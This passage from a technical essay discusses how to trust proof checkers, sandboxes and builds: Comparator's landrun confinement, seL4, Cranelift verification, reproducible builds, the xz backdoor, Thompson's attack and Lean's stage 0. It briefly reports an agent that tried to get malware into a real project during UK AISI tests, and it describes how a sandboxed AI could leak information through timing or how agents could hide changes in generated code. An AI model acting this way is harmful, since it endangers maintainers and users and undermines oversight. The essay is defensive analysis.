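### Can agents write and repair these proofs?

Agents can now write substantial proofs about programs. In slides from 2026, de Moura reports that ten agents built a small programming language in Lean in one weekend. They proved 52 theorems, including the correctness of five compiler optimizations, in about 7,400 lines, and he wrote none of the code. In the Lean FRO's Hex project, staff write specifications for algebra software, and agents write the programs and proofs. The Lean FRO says the results already compete with the best unverified software.

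These are new programs, so they don't show how well agents can repair the proof of an established checker after a patch. Repair may be easier, because most of the old proof usually still applies. But the agent has to work with other people's definitions and lemmas, and it can't choose a program that is easier to verify. Candle or Lean4Lean would be a good place to test this, since a second checker can check the result.

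### What a verified checker costs

Lean4Lean takes about a third longer than the official kernel, which seems reasonable for a second check. Running a checker directly inside a proof assistant can be far slower. In Dandelion's early tests in HOL4, a single multiplication of very large fractions took up to six hours, so its developers turned to CakeML.

Missing features are a bigger obstacle. A mathematician can't replace Rocq's kernel with a checker that doesn't support the standard library. Lean4Lean supports the libraries people use, but its correctness proof is incomplete. Developers who want both library support and a complete proof have to update the proof whenever the kernel changes, and Lean's kernel changes often.

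This work also takes rare skills. CakeML's publication list has a first paper on verifying HOL Light from 2013, and the Candle paper followed nine years later. Myreen and Kumar co-wrote both. If agents take over the repairs, a project may need fewer people who can write such proofs, but it will still need people who understand the logic.

When a patch changes the logic itself, an agent could prove that the kernel follows the new rules perfectly even if those rules allow a proof of False. Lean 4, for example, introduced new rules for nested inductive types and structures, so Carneiro's earlier proof of Lean's consistency no longer directly applies.

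## Accepting patches to the sandbox

If a faulty patch makes Lean's kernel accept a false proof, the proof file still exists, and anyone can recheck it after the developers fix the kernel. A sandbox leaves no such record, and it has to confine a program while the program runs. By the time somebody discovers a fault, the program may have copied private files or altered the tools used for later checks.

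A wrong answer defeats the purpose of a proof checker, but it doesn't necessarily make a sandbox insecure. Wasmtime is a sandbox that runs untrusted programs in a portable format called WebAssembly. According to its *What is considered a security vulnerability?*, a bug that makes a program compute wrong values isn't a security vulnerability as long as the effects stay inside the sandbox. So the reviewer of a sandbox patch can concentrate on what confined code could read, change or run after the patch that it couldn't before.

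### How Comparator judges an untrusted proof

Lean's developers first built Comparator, the tool they recommend for untrusted proofs, for a series of competitions in which language models solve mathematical problems. The user supplies a trusted file, which states the theorem and leaves a gap for the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The submitter supplies a second file with the same statement and a complete proof. Lean's *Comparator* describes the steps that follow:

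| Step | Does the submitter's code run? | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Build and export the trusted file | No | Comparator uses the sandbox here only as an extra precaution. |
| Build the submission | Yes | The sandbox |
| Export the finished proof as plain text | No, but the export tool reads a file that the submitter's code helped produce. | The sandbox and the export tool |
| Compare the two statements, with every definition they use, and check the axioms | No | Comparator's own code |
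| Replay the proof | No | Lean's kernel or, if the user turns on nanoda, at least one of the two kernels |

The build is the dangerous step because it runs the submission's metaprograms. Comparator confines it with landrun, which uses Landlock, the Linux feature that a typo disabled in xz. The build can read the entire file system but can write only to the project's build folder and device files. This protects the trusted statement from changes but doesn't keep files secret, so it would be sensible to run Comparator on a machine with no confidential files.

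After the export, the proof is inert text. Comparator avoids loading Lean's compiled proof files because Lean copies them directly into memory, where a specially made file could do harm.

Extra kernels can't make up for a sandbox failure during the build. If the submission changed the trusted statement, every kernel could correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The user also must not have compiled the submission before running Comparator, because the submitter's code would have run unconfined and could have made the same change.

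A user can rely less on landrun by getting a complete prebuilt copy of the project, because Comparator then skips the build. Somebody still has to run the submitter's code, but they can do it on a disposable machine and copy only the results. The export tool still has to read a binary file from an untrusted source, so the sandbox remains useful for that step.

Comparator's documentation also mentions a vulnerability in landrun "that will be fixed in Linux 7.1". Anyone with an older version of Linux needs to start Comparator with a longer command that adds a separate Linux restriction. Version 7.1 was presumably out by July 7, 2026, when Guo (2026), in *LoongArch*, was testing patches on a pre-release version of Linux 7.2. Lean's developers could warn users and provide a workaround, but the fix had to come from Linux, whose maintainers accept AI-assisted patches if a person signs off on them.

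Some challenges leave a definition for the submitter to fill in, and Comparator alone can't determine whether such a solution is acceptable. For example, a challenge might require a statement X and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when X is. The author wants X to be "true" or "false", but a submitter could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial. According to Lean's documentation, such solutions always need another check, possibly by a person.

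### Testing patches to the sandbox's settings

A patch can weaken a sandbox without changing the sandbox's code. lean-eval is a benchmark in which solvers submit Lean proofs for Comparator to check. In its security policy for lean-eval, Lean warns that a patch could weaken the confinement by changing the version of landrun or Comparator, or by editing a problem's build settings.

The policy lists 18 steps in judging a submission, and only one runs the submitter's Lean code. The others are safe only as long as they don't run it. Under one rule, the step that prepares the project must not build anything the submitter controls, because that step runs outside the sandbox. A patch broke this rule in April 2026, and the developers reverted it in May. A reviewer who looked only for changes to landrun would have had no reason to stop that patch.

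Every patch to lean-eval now has to pass three tests:

- A fake submission tries to write to five places, and only the one permitted write may succeed.
- The test system plants fake passwords and keys among its settings, and the submission must see only a short list of harmless ones.
- A script rejects any outside tool that the project hasn't fixed to an exact version.

The first two tests also run before each real submission. This matters because landrun silently runs programs without confinement on a Linux system that doesn't support Landlock. The xz typo similarly left the program running normally without its sandbox. A test that attempts something forbidden can catch both kinds of failure, but a test that only checks whether valid proofs still pass would miss them.

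Like the false proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena, these tests cover only what somebody thought to try. According to the policy, the first test could also miss a problem if Comparator's real settings stopped matching those in the test. The developers therefore have to repeat two further experiments by hand after changing versions.

Fixing the versions prevents an outside project from changing the sandbox without a patch to lean-eval, but it also delays security fixes until somebody updates the version. According to Lean's instructions, solvers should install the same versions when they test their proofs at home. Sebastian Ullrich wrote in reply to Voss (2025), *Can Lean REPL/LeanInteract be sandboxed?*, that Mathlib's automated tests also use landrun.

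### seL4 patches have to wait for their proofs

Landrun can confine a program only if Linux works correctly, and Linux is far too large for anyone to prove correct. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating system kernel that does as little as possible and leaves tasks such as managing files to ordinary programs. One of its main jobs is to isolate programs from each other, so it can serve as the base of a sandbox.

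seL4's developers proved in Isabelle that its C code matches a specification, and that the specification implies the security properties they wanted. The proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as buffer overflows. According to seL4's website, they later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler or linker.

According to seL4's *Pull Requests*, anyone may propose a change that breaks the proof, but nobody may merge it into the main version until someone has updated the proof. A patch needs no proof update if the existing proof still works, or if the patch leaves the source code of the verified configurations unchanged. In the second case, the patch may still affect people who use seL4 on a processor or with settings that the proof doesn't cover.

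Patches also need at least one approving review, and nontrivial ones should usually get two. A person with commit rights can approve exceptions to the required tests, including the proofs, so enforcement of the test requirement still depends partly on who has those rights.

seL4's proof requirement seems like the best published model for a sandbox that coding agents help to maintain, since the proof has to work whoever wrote the patch. But maintaining the proofs takes a lot of work. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) puts them at more than a million lines, and *The seL4 GitHub test suite* (Klein) gives three to four hours for a full run on a rented server. Repairing a proof can take much longer than running it. For bigger repairs, the project's guide suggests asking the seL4 Foundation about finding money or volunteers, so a useful patch could wait a long time.

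Comparator doesn't run on seL4, and moving it there would require more than replacing landrun. Lean and its build tools expect an ordinary operating system, so somebody would have to provide the services seL4 lacks without giving the submission new ways to interfere.

### Checking compiled WebAssembly

Engines such as Wasmtime compile WebAssembly programs to machine code. The compiler confines each program by adding checks, such as ones that keep it within its own memory. If the compiler leaves out a check or adds a wrong one, the sandbox may fail. *VeriWasm* notes that compiler bugs have broken this kind of isolation before.

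VeriWasm, published in 2021, examines compiled machine code and accepts it only if it can establish that the program stays within its memory. Its developers also proved the checking method sound. This kind of check is the closest equivalent to a proof certificate for a sandbox. If an engine checked every program this way before running it, a faulty compiler patch would usually lead to a rejected program rather than a sandbox escape. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) applies formal proof to a related way of confining machine code.

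VeriWasm's check protects only those who use it, and Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) doesn't list VeriWasm among the project's existing security measures.

Developers of Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler, also tried this idea. In late 2023, they began attaching facts about memory to each program, which a separate part of the compiler could check against the finished machine code. This would have removed most of the compiler from the trusted base. The method basically worked for static memories, whose address range Wasmtime reserves in advance, but never for dynamic memories, which Wasmtime may have to move as they grow.

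The developers then kept adding optimizations to Cranelift without updating the checks, and removed the feature in March 2026. In *PCC*, cfallin (2026), who wrote the patch, still thinks the approach can work, but wants the next version to handle every memory configuration before anyone merges it. That might have helped, but even a complete system would have become outdated if later patches didn't have to pass its checks.

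### A verified compiler with a critical bug

Cranelift uses written rules to choose machine instructions. One rule, for instance, computes an absolute value by comparing the number with zero and negating it if it is negative. A tool called Crocus checks these rules with an SMT solver. Developers describe what each part of a rule should compute, and the solver searches for an input on which the original operation and the machine instructions give different results.

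A Crocus developer, posting as avanhatt (2024), proposed adding the tool to Wasmtime's own repository, partly because a separate copy risked going out of date. Reviewers checked only that the core of the tool looked plausible. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime 26.0* lists initial support for Crocus among that version's changes.

In spring 2026, Wasmtime's developers spent three weeks using language models to search the project for vulnerabilities. They found 11, two of them critical. With one more that a user reported, the total was triple the number of advisories the project had published in all of 2025. One of the critical bugs, in Cranelift's rules for ARM processors, could let a program escape the sandbox.

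Researchers had formally verified these rules with Crocus and published the work. But a patch in Wasmtime 32.0.0 introduced the bug, and nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the developers updated the model, verification exposed the bug. Crocus was in the repository and could have caught the bad patch, but developers weren't required to run it on a current model before merging.

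In response, Bytecode Alliance promised to speed up work on automatically checking every change to the rules. The developers also planned to require a search with language models before giving new features full support. They had also found a gap in their fuzzer, which tested whether the sandbox passed valid text between programs correctly but didn't try invalid text. Invalid text was involved in three of the 11 vulnerabilities.

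The proposed check would probably use Arrival, the successor to Crocus. In *The new rule verifier* (Jang, 2026), one of Arrival's developers said in January that they planned to add it to Wasmtime in the spring. In *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics*, McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested Arrival on the ARM rules needed for the core of WebAssembly. It proved 10,807 cases correct and ran out of time on 27.

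Arrival also found a bug in a rule that Crocus had passed. A signed 8-bit number ranges from −128 to 127, so 128, the result of dividing −128 by −1, doesn't fit. Cranelift is supposed to stop the program when this happens. To detect −128, the compiled code subtracted 1 and tested whether the result was out of range. But it used 32-bit numbers, where −129 fits, so the program continued with a wrong answer.

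Crocus checks rules one at a time and can't represent a program being stopped. Arrival followed a chain of 12 rules and used ARM's own description of what each instruction does. The bug didn't threaten WebAssembly's sandbox, because WebAssembly has no 8-bit arithmetic of this kind, but it could have affected other users of Cranelift.

The check should be fast enough for the developers to require it. With a limit of 60 seconds per case, Arrival took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and left 55 cases undecided instead of 27. McLoughlin and colleagues suggest running it nightly or weekly, and perhaps running a smaller selection on each patch that changes the rules.

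People still have to trust some handwritten descriptions, including those of Cranelift's internal language and of the outside functions its rules call. Arrival doesn't cover the compiler's earlier optimizations, and it relies on cvc5 and Z3 to give correct answers. A faulty patch to either solver could let a bad compiler rule pass and so weaken a sandbox, even if the sandbox contains none of the solver's code.

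### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel for jobs such as filtering network traffic. Before a program runs, the eBPF verifier examines it and rejects it unless it appears safe. A compiler then usually turns the accepted program into machine code. A mistake in the verifier or the compiler can break the sandbox.

Much of the verifier's work is tracking the range of values a number could have. Suppose a program reads entry i of a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 15. If the verifier calculates that i must be between 0 and 15, it can allow the read. If a bad patch made it calculate the same range even though i could be as high as 31, it would allow the program to read past the end of the table.

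*Verifying the Verifier*, a 2023 paper cited in *SafeJIT* (2026), turns the C code for these calculations into formulas and uses an SMT solver to look for values outside the calculated range. This method found errors in older versions of Linux and proved the range calculations sound in the newest version tested. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the verifier or later patches.

For the compilers, McLoughlin and colleagues describe a verified framework called Jitterbug, which proves a more complete form of correctness than Arrival but works only for compilers with much simpler instruction selection than Cranelift's.

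Linux does not appear to require either proof before merging a patch. In July 2026, a reviewer asked Guo for test results on a set of patches adding eBPF features for one type of processor, and Guo posted the results. syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) records an AI system reading a patch to the ARM compiler and deciding that it was worth fuzzing. A decision to fuzz carries little risk because the fuzzer then runs the code, but if the AI wrongly decides against fuzzing, a harmful patch could miss a test that might have exposed it.

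### Hardware, timing and settings

All of these proofs assume that the hardware works as described. If a memory error changes a permission that seL4 set correctly, the sandboxed program may gain access it shouldn't have, even though seL4's code is correct. Rerunning the job on another machine can expose a wrong result, but it can't undo what an escaped program did on the first one.

Most of the proofs also leave out timing. A confined program may be able to learn a secret from how long another program takes, without reading that program's memory. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) partly addresses this by giving Cranelift operations whose running time doesn't depend on secret data, but these protect only the programs that use them. Timing leaks matter little for Comparator's verdicts, since learning a secret doesn't make a false proof valid. They matter more when the sandbox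 is supposed to stop an AI system from passing information out.

Settings can determine whether a bug is dangerous. According to Julia's *Wasmtime*, the critical Cranelift bug affected only ARM processors and programs with 64-bit memory, a feature that is on by default. It also didn't affect anyone who had left on Wasmtime's protections against Spectre, a family of timing attacks on processors. Those protections exist for a different reason, and somebody might well turn them off to make programs run faster. A patch that changes one default setting may therefore need as careful a review as a patch to the compiler.

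## Building and releasing the program that was reviewed

Reviewers read source code, but most users run a compiled program that somebody else built. Lean's *Supported Platforms*, for example, points users to release builds on GitHub and recommends installing them with the elan tool. If an attacker changes a program while a server is compiling it, users get an altered kernel even though the source is clean, and reviews, tests and proofs of the source would not detect the change.

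Cautious users could compile everything themselves, but few do. Reproducible builds let a few people check the released program for everyone else.

### How a reproducible build works

Levsen (2026), in *Reproducing Debian in the real world*, quotes the usual definition. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the released files bit for bit. In practice, this takes four steps:

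1. The project fixes the inputs, including the exact version of the source, the compiler and every library. Debian's build servers record these details in a file for each package.
2. Developers remove anything that changes from one build to the next. Levsen lists timestamps as the most common problem, followed by the name of the folder in which the build ran.
3. Other people rebuild the program on their own machines.
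4. Everyone computes a hash of the result, which is a short fingerprint of a file, and compares it with the hash of the released program.

As a toy example, suppose a compiler turns a source file into the number 42 and adds the date of the build. A simple hash of the resulting number is its remainder when divided by 97.

| Build | Resulting file | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| May 4, 2026 | 4220260504 | 24 |
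| May 5, 2026 | 4220260505 | 25 |
| Either day, using the date of the last source change (April 30) | 4220260430 | 47 |

The first two builds come from the same untampered source, but their hashes differ, so a user can't tell this harmless difference from tampering. Using the date of the last source change solves the problem because that date is the same for everyone. Real hashes, such as SHA-256 hashes, are much longer, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

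If several independent rebuilders get the released hash, an attacker who wants to tamper with the build unnoticed has to compromise all of them. But a match doesn't show whether the source is any good, since, as Levsen notes, insecure software is still insecure when built reproducibly.

### How much software can people rebuild exactly?

The published rates vary a lot, partly because they measure different things:

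| Software | Comparison | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, May 2026 | Packages that Debian distributes, against rebuilds under the recorded conditions | 97.2% |
| The same release, undated count | Repeated builds under varied conditions | 95.4% |
| Nixpkgs, 2017 to 2023 | Original packages, against rebuilds in 2024 | 69% to 91% |
| Popular Python packages | Published packages, against rebuilds by two automatic tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |

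Both Debian figures are for amd64, the processor type in most PCs. Levsen's 97.2% comes from a service that tries to repeat Debian's own build process. Reproducible Builds, a project that coordinates much of this work, reports 95.4% from tests for conditions that could change the result, and counts packages that failed to build as failures. Only the comparison behind Levsen's figure uses the packages that people install, so the other could not reveal tampering with them.

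Nixpkgs is a very large software collection for the package manager Nix. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, ran 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of it. They compared each result with the file Nix's servers had originally produced, up to seven years earlier. Over 99% of the packages still built, and the share that matched exactly rose to about 91% by April 2023. About 15% of the mismatches contained a build date.

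Reproducibility can also disappear suddenly. In the June 2020 snapshot, the reproducibility rate for Python packages fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%, because an update to the installer pip had changed how it compiled them. A harmless patch to one tool can therefore disable this check for thousands of programs. Malka and colleagues also examined 100 changes that made packages reproducible again, and found no sign in 93 of them that the developers had reproducibility in mind.

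The low Python figures come from a study of 12,180 releases that Reproducible Builds (2026) summarizes. Many of the mismatches were harmless. A tool that ignores such differences accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source. Unlike a hash comparison, this approach requires trust in how the tool classifies differences as harmless.

In May 2026, Debian stopped letting new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing packages that stop being reproducible, move into the version that will become its next release (*bits from the release team*, 2026). It still allows exceptions if developers explain why they can't fix the problem (Debian, 2026).

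Readers can't infer much about any particular verifier from these averages. It is unclear whether anyone regularly rebuilds the official downloads of Lean, Rocq or Z3 and publishes the hashes. Debian users can run a command that lists which of their installed packages Debian's service couldn't reproduce (60 of 2,268 in Levsen's example), but the command doesn't cover programs downloaded directly from GitHub.

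### Why projects do or don't adopt the practice

Fourné, Wermke and colleagues interviewed 24 participants in the Reproducible Builds project for *It's like flossing your teeth* (2023). Security was only one of their reasons for adopting the practice. Some saw reproducibility as a sign of quality, and it also makes earlier build results easier to reuse.

The obstacles included the workload, a lack of support from employers, and unhelpful communication with the software's original developers. Some people thought full reproducibility was possible only in theory, but the results for Debian and Nixpkgs are good evidence against this. The interviews are less informative about projects that never attempted reproducibility, because everyone interviewed was already involved in it.

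A blog post by openSUSE's Rust maintainer, *Reproducible Builds* (2024), is much harsher. It says that reproducible builds "have no impact on the security of a supply chain" and take a lot of time and energy. In an interview with the Reproducible Builds project (2022), the security researcher David A. Wheeler called them important, but first pointed out that attackers mostly exploit developers' accidental mistakes. Rebuilding a program doesn't remove those mistakes.

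A rebuild can expose a build server that alters programs, so "no impact" is an overstatement. The effort is also easier to justify for a proof kernel than for most software, because there are few kernels and a lot may depend on each one.

### Would reproducible builds have exposed the xz backdoor?

Rebuilding xz from the release archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because the archive contained the script that activated it. Everyone who built from the archive under the same conditions would have got the same backdoored program, with matching hashes.

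The xz release archive differed from the public repository, but comparing the two file by file tends to raise false alarms. Maintainers often add manual pages and ready-made setup scripts to an archive so that users need fewer tools to build it. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, therefore proposes compiling both versions and comparing the results. If the additions are harmless and the build is reproducible, the compiled programs should be identical.

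Malka tried this on NixOS, a Linux distribution based on Nixpkgs. The two compiled libraries matched for a clean version of xz. They also matched for the backdoored version, because the attacker's script checked which system it was running on and did not insert the backdoor on NixOS. The libraries differed only after Malka changed a setting to activate the backdoor. The one built from the archive was then 258 kilobytes instead of 210 and contained a function known from earlier reports on the attack.

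So this comparison would probably have worked if somebody had run it on the systems the attacker was targeting. On other systems, it would have found nothing because, as Malka acknowledges, it detects only changes that affect the compiled program. It would also have found nothing if the attacker had put the script in the repository too, although reviewers could then have read the script.

Distributions can avoid part of the problem by building from the archive that GitHub generates from the repository. NixOS couldn't easily do this for xz because the tools needed to build xz from the repository depend on xz. Another solution is to make the creation of the archive reproducible, as the developers of the PostgreSQL database did, so that anyone can generate the archive from the public source and compare it with the official one.

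A verifier project that builds its releases directly from a public commit has no handmade archive to worry about. Users still need to know which commit a release came from, which can be hard to establish. In one of the studies that Reproducible Builds summarizes, the usual method of looking for a matching version label failed for about 15% of 2,984 Python packages.

### Thompson's compiler attack

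All these comparisons depend on the compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could add a backdoor that appears in no source code. Helsing's *Trusting trust* outlines the attack, in which a bad compiler adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds the code that carries out both steps. The source code of the login program and the compiler can both be clean, because each compiler passes the attack on to the next.

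*finding bottom turtle* compares Thompson's compiler attack to tampering with a released program. Rebuilding a tampered release from source removes the backdoor and reveals the tampering. In Thompson's attack, the compiler inserts the backdoor, so everyone who rebuilds the program with that compiler gets the same backdoor and the hashes match. An attacker interested in verifiers could target a proof kernel instead of the login program in Thompson's example.

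Such an attack would be hard to keep working for years. In *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, a thread on the OCaml forum, one participant argued that an old C compiler couldn't have been designed to attack a language that didn't exist yet. Another replied that the attack could look for patterns in the machine code that programs write, because there are many programming languages but only about three common types of machine code.

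### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. It requires the suspect compiler A, its source code S, and a second compiler T that has no connection with A.

1. Compile S with T. The result, B, differs from A byte for byte, because T generates different machine code. But if T is honest, B behaves as S says it should.
2. Compile S with B.
3. Compile S with A.
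4. Compare the results of steps 2 and 3.

If A contains no hidden code, A and B implement the same source, so they should produce identical programs. If A adds hidden code to new versions of itself, the program from step 3 contains that code and the one from step 2 doesn't.

The test works only if the compiler's build is reproducible and T can compile S. It also can't detect a backdoor written openly into S. T can be slow, and it doesn't have to compile anything else. A reader's comment on LWN adds that T doesn't have to be completely trustworthy either, as long as any attack in T differs from the one in A. Independent proof checkers carry the same risk of a shared fault.

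Rocq and HOL Light are written in OCaml, so they depend on its compiler. OCaml's standard build starts from a compiled version of the compiler stored in the repository, about 3 megabytes that people can't easily read. According to a participant in the OCaml thread, Camlboot's developers, who built a separate way of building OCaml, used diverse double-compiling to confirm that the stored compiler for version 4.07 was clean. That version is old, and later ones would need their own test or a record of how developers produced them from 4.07.

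Another participant thought people were claiming too much even for version 4.07. Camlboot relies on an already compiled Scheme system and includes large generated tables that nobody could realistically review.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Developers use bootstrappable builds to reduce the amount of compiled code they must trust at the start. They begin with a program so small that a person can check every byte. It builds a very simple assembler, which builds a better one, and so on up to a modern C compiler. Malka describes a starting program of 357 bytes from developers of Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, and Helsing describes one of 256 bytes.

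People still have to trust the processor, whatever runs the first steps, and the source code at every stage, which is far longer than 256 bytes. But they can read source code, whereas almost nobody can find a backdoor in a large compiled program.

### The generated code in Lean's repository

Most of Lean's front end and compiler is written in Lean, so building Lean requires an existing Lean compiler. The repository therefore includes C code that an earlier version of Lean generated. The build instructions call this code stage 0. An ordinary C compiler turns it into a working Lean compiler, which then compiles the current Lean source to make stage 1. Stage 1 can compile the same source again to make stage 2, and stage 2 can make stage 3.

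Developers can compare stages 2 and 3, which should be identical. This can catch some mistakes, but it wouldn't expose Thompson's attack. If stage 0 contained code that copied itself into every new compiler, stages 2 and 3 would both contain it and still match.

Developers replace stage 0 whenever the Lean source needs newer features. A reviewer can't reasonably be expected to read all the generated C, so it is safer to regenerate it. Lean's developers prefer to automate this. Their automated checks are also meant to keep patches that change stage 0 out of the normal merge queue, so an administrator has to merge them separately. This rule makes sense for patches from coding agents, since an agent could otherwise hide a change among thousands of lines of generated code.

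In *stage0* (Berman, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021), a thread on Lean's forum, Yury Kudryashov asked about a self-replicating attack on stage 0 the day after Freund published his findings on xz. Henrik Böving answered that a bot or a trusted contributor nearly always updates stage 0, but added that the xz attacker had also been a trusted contributor.

Breitner then wrote a tool to check the history. For each update, it builds Lean from the previous stage 0 and the source code at that time, then compares the newly generated C with the C that the developers committed. Each check takes about 15 minutes. Some checks failed at first, often because developers had rearranged the project's history after generating the code. The tool or Breitner had to find the original commits, and a few cases needed repairs by hand.

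By June 20, 2024, Breitner had traced the current stage 0 back to November 25, 2020, in 1,088 steps. If somebody had slipped hidden code into stage 0 between those dates, the generated code should not have matched it. A backdoor could still date from before November 2020, or be in the ordinary source, where reviewers would have had a chance to see it. When another user asked whether they could trust his verification, Breitner pointed out that anyone can run the audit again.

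A bad stage 0 would affect parts of Lean differently. The official kernel is written in C++, so Lean's compiler doesn't compile it, but it is in the same program as code that Lean's compiler produced. Comparator and the tool that exports proofs are Lean programs, so a bad compiler could affect them directly. Nanoda is written in Rust, but it checks a file that the export tool wrote, so using it still requires some trust in Lean's compiler.

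Diverse double-compiling would be a stronger test than Breitner's audit, but it needs a second compiler that can compile Lean's source. Carneiro asked in the thread whether Lean 4's history contains a working compiler written in C++, and hopes to replace the long chain with a few compilers. Z3's problem is simpler because it is written in C++ and doesn't compile itself, so its users can concentrate on the C++ compiler.

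### Signed build records and agents with access to build systems

A signed build record identifies the source, instructions and build service that produced a file with a particular hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of standards for such records and for protecting the services that make them. Sigstore provides tools for signing software without keeping a secret key for years. It also puts signatures in a public log, where a project can look for signatures it didn't make.

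These records could have helped with xz. If distributions had accepted only archives with a record from a trusted build service, the attacker couldn't have uploaded a handmade archive. But if an attacker takes over the build service, it may sign a valid record for a malicious program. According to Fourné and colleagues, the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds made people much more aware of how much they trusted build systems.

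Others can check the service's record by rebuilding the program independently. Malka and colleagues want several builders to publish signed hashes, and package managers to install a program only if enough of the hashes match. They wrote in 2025 that most of the infrastructure for this didn't exist. Some of it is now under development. Reproducible Builds reports that Malka has since presented Lila, which monitors Nix builds without relying on a single organization. Levsen has asked other people to run rebuilding services for Debian, so that users don't have to trust him alone.

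Coding agents make this more urgent if projects let them change build scripts or publish releases. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to get malware into a real project and failed because the maintainer closed its patch. An agent with permission to publish releases wouldn't have needed the maintainer's approval. This case is only indirect evidence about build systems, since the agent submitted an ordinary patch.

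A project can limit the danger by testing agents' patches on machines that have no signing keys and building releases on a separate machine after a person approves the merge. This protection fails if an agent can edit the release script without review. For a verifier, a change to that script is as critical to soundness as a change to the kernel, because either can give users a program that accepts false proofs.

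### Downloaded proof caches

Lean users usually download compiled copies of Mathlib's proofs instead of spending hours rechecking them. Lean's instructions for Comparator allow this if the user trusts that nobody has modified the copies, for example by changing a definition.

If an attacker changed the cached definition of "prime" to include every odd number, Goldbach's conjecture would be easy to prove, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The trusted and submitted statements would both use the changed definition, so Comparator would report a match. Extra kernels would also accept the proof, because it would be valid for the definition they received. They might reject it only if it used an existing Mathlib result about primes that the change had made false.

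Someone who wants to rely on an important proof can avoid this by building Mathlib from source, as Anthropic did with every theorem in its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For everyday work, it would be enough for several independent parties to build each version of Mathlib and publish hashes of the compiled files, provided those files come out the same each time.
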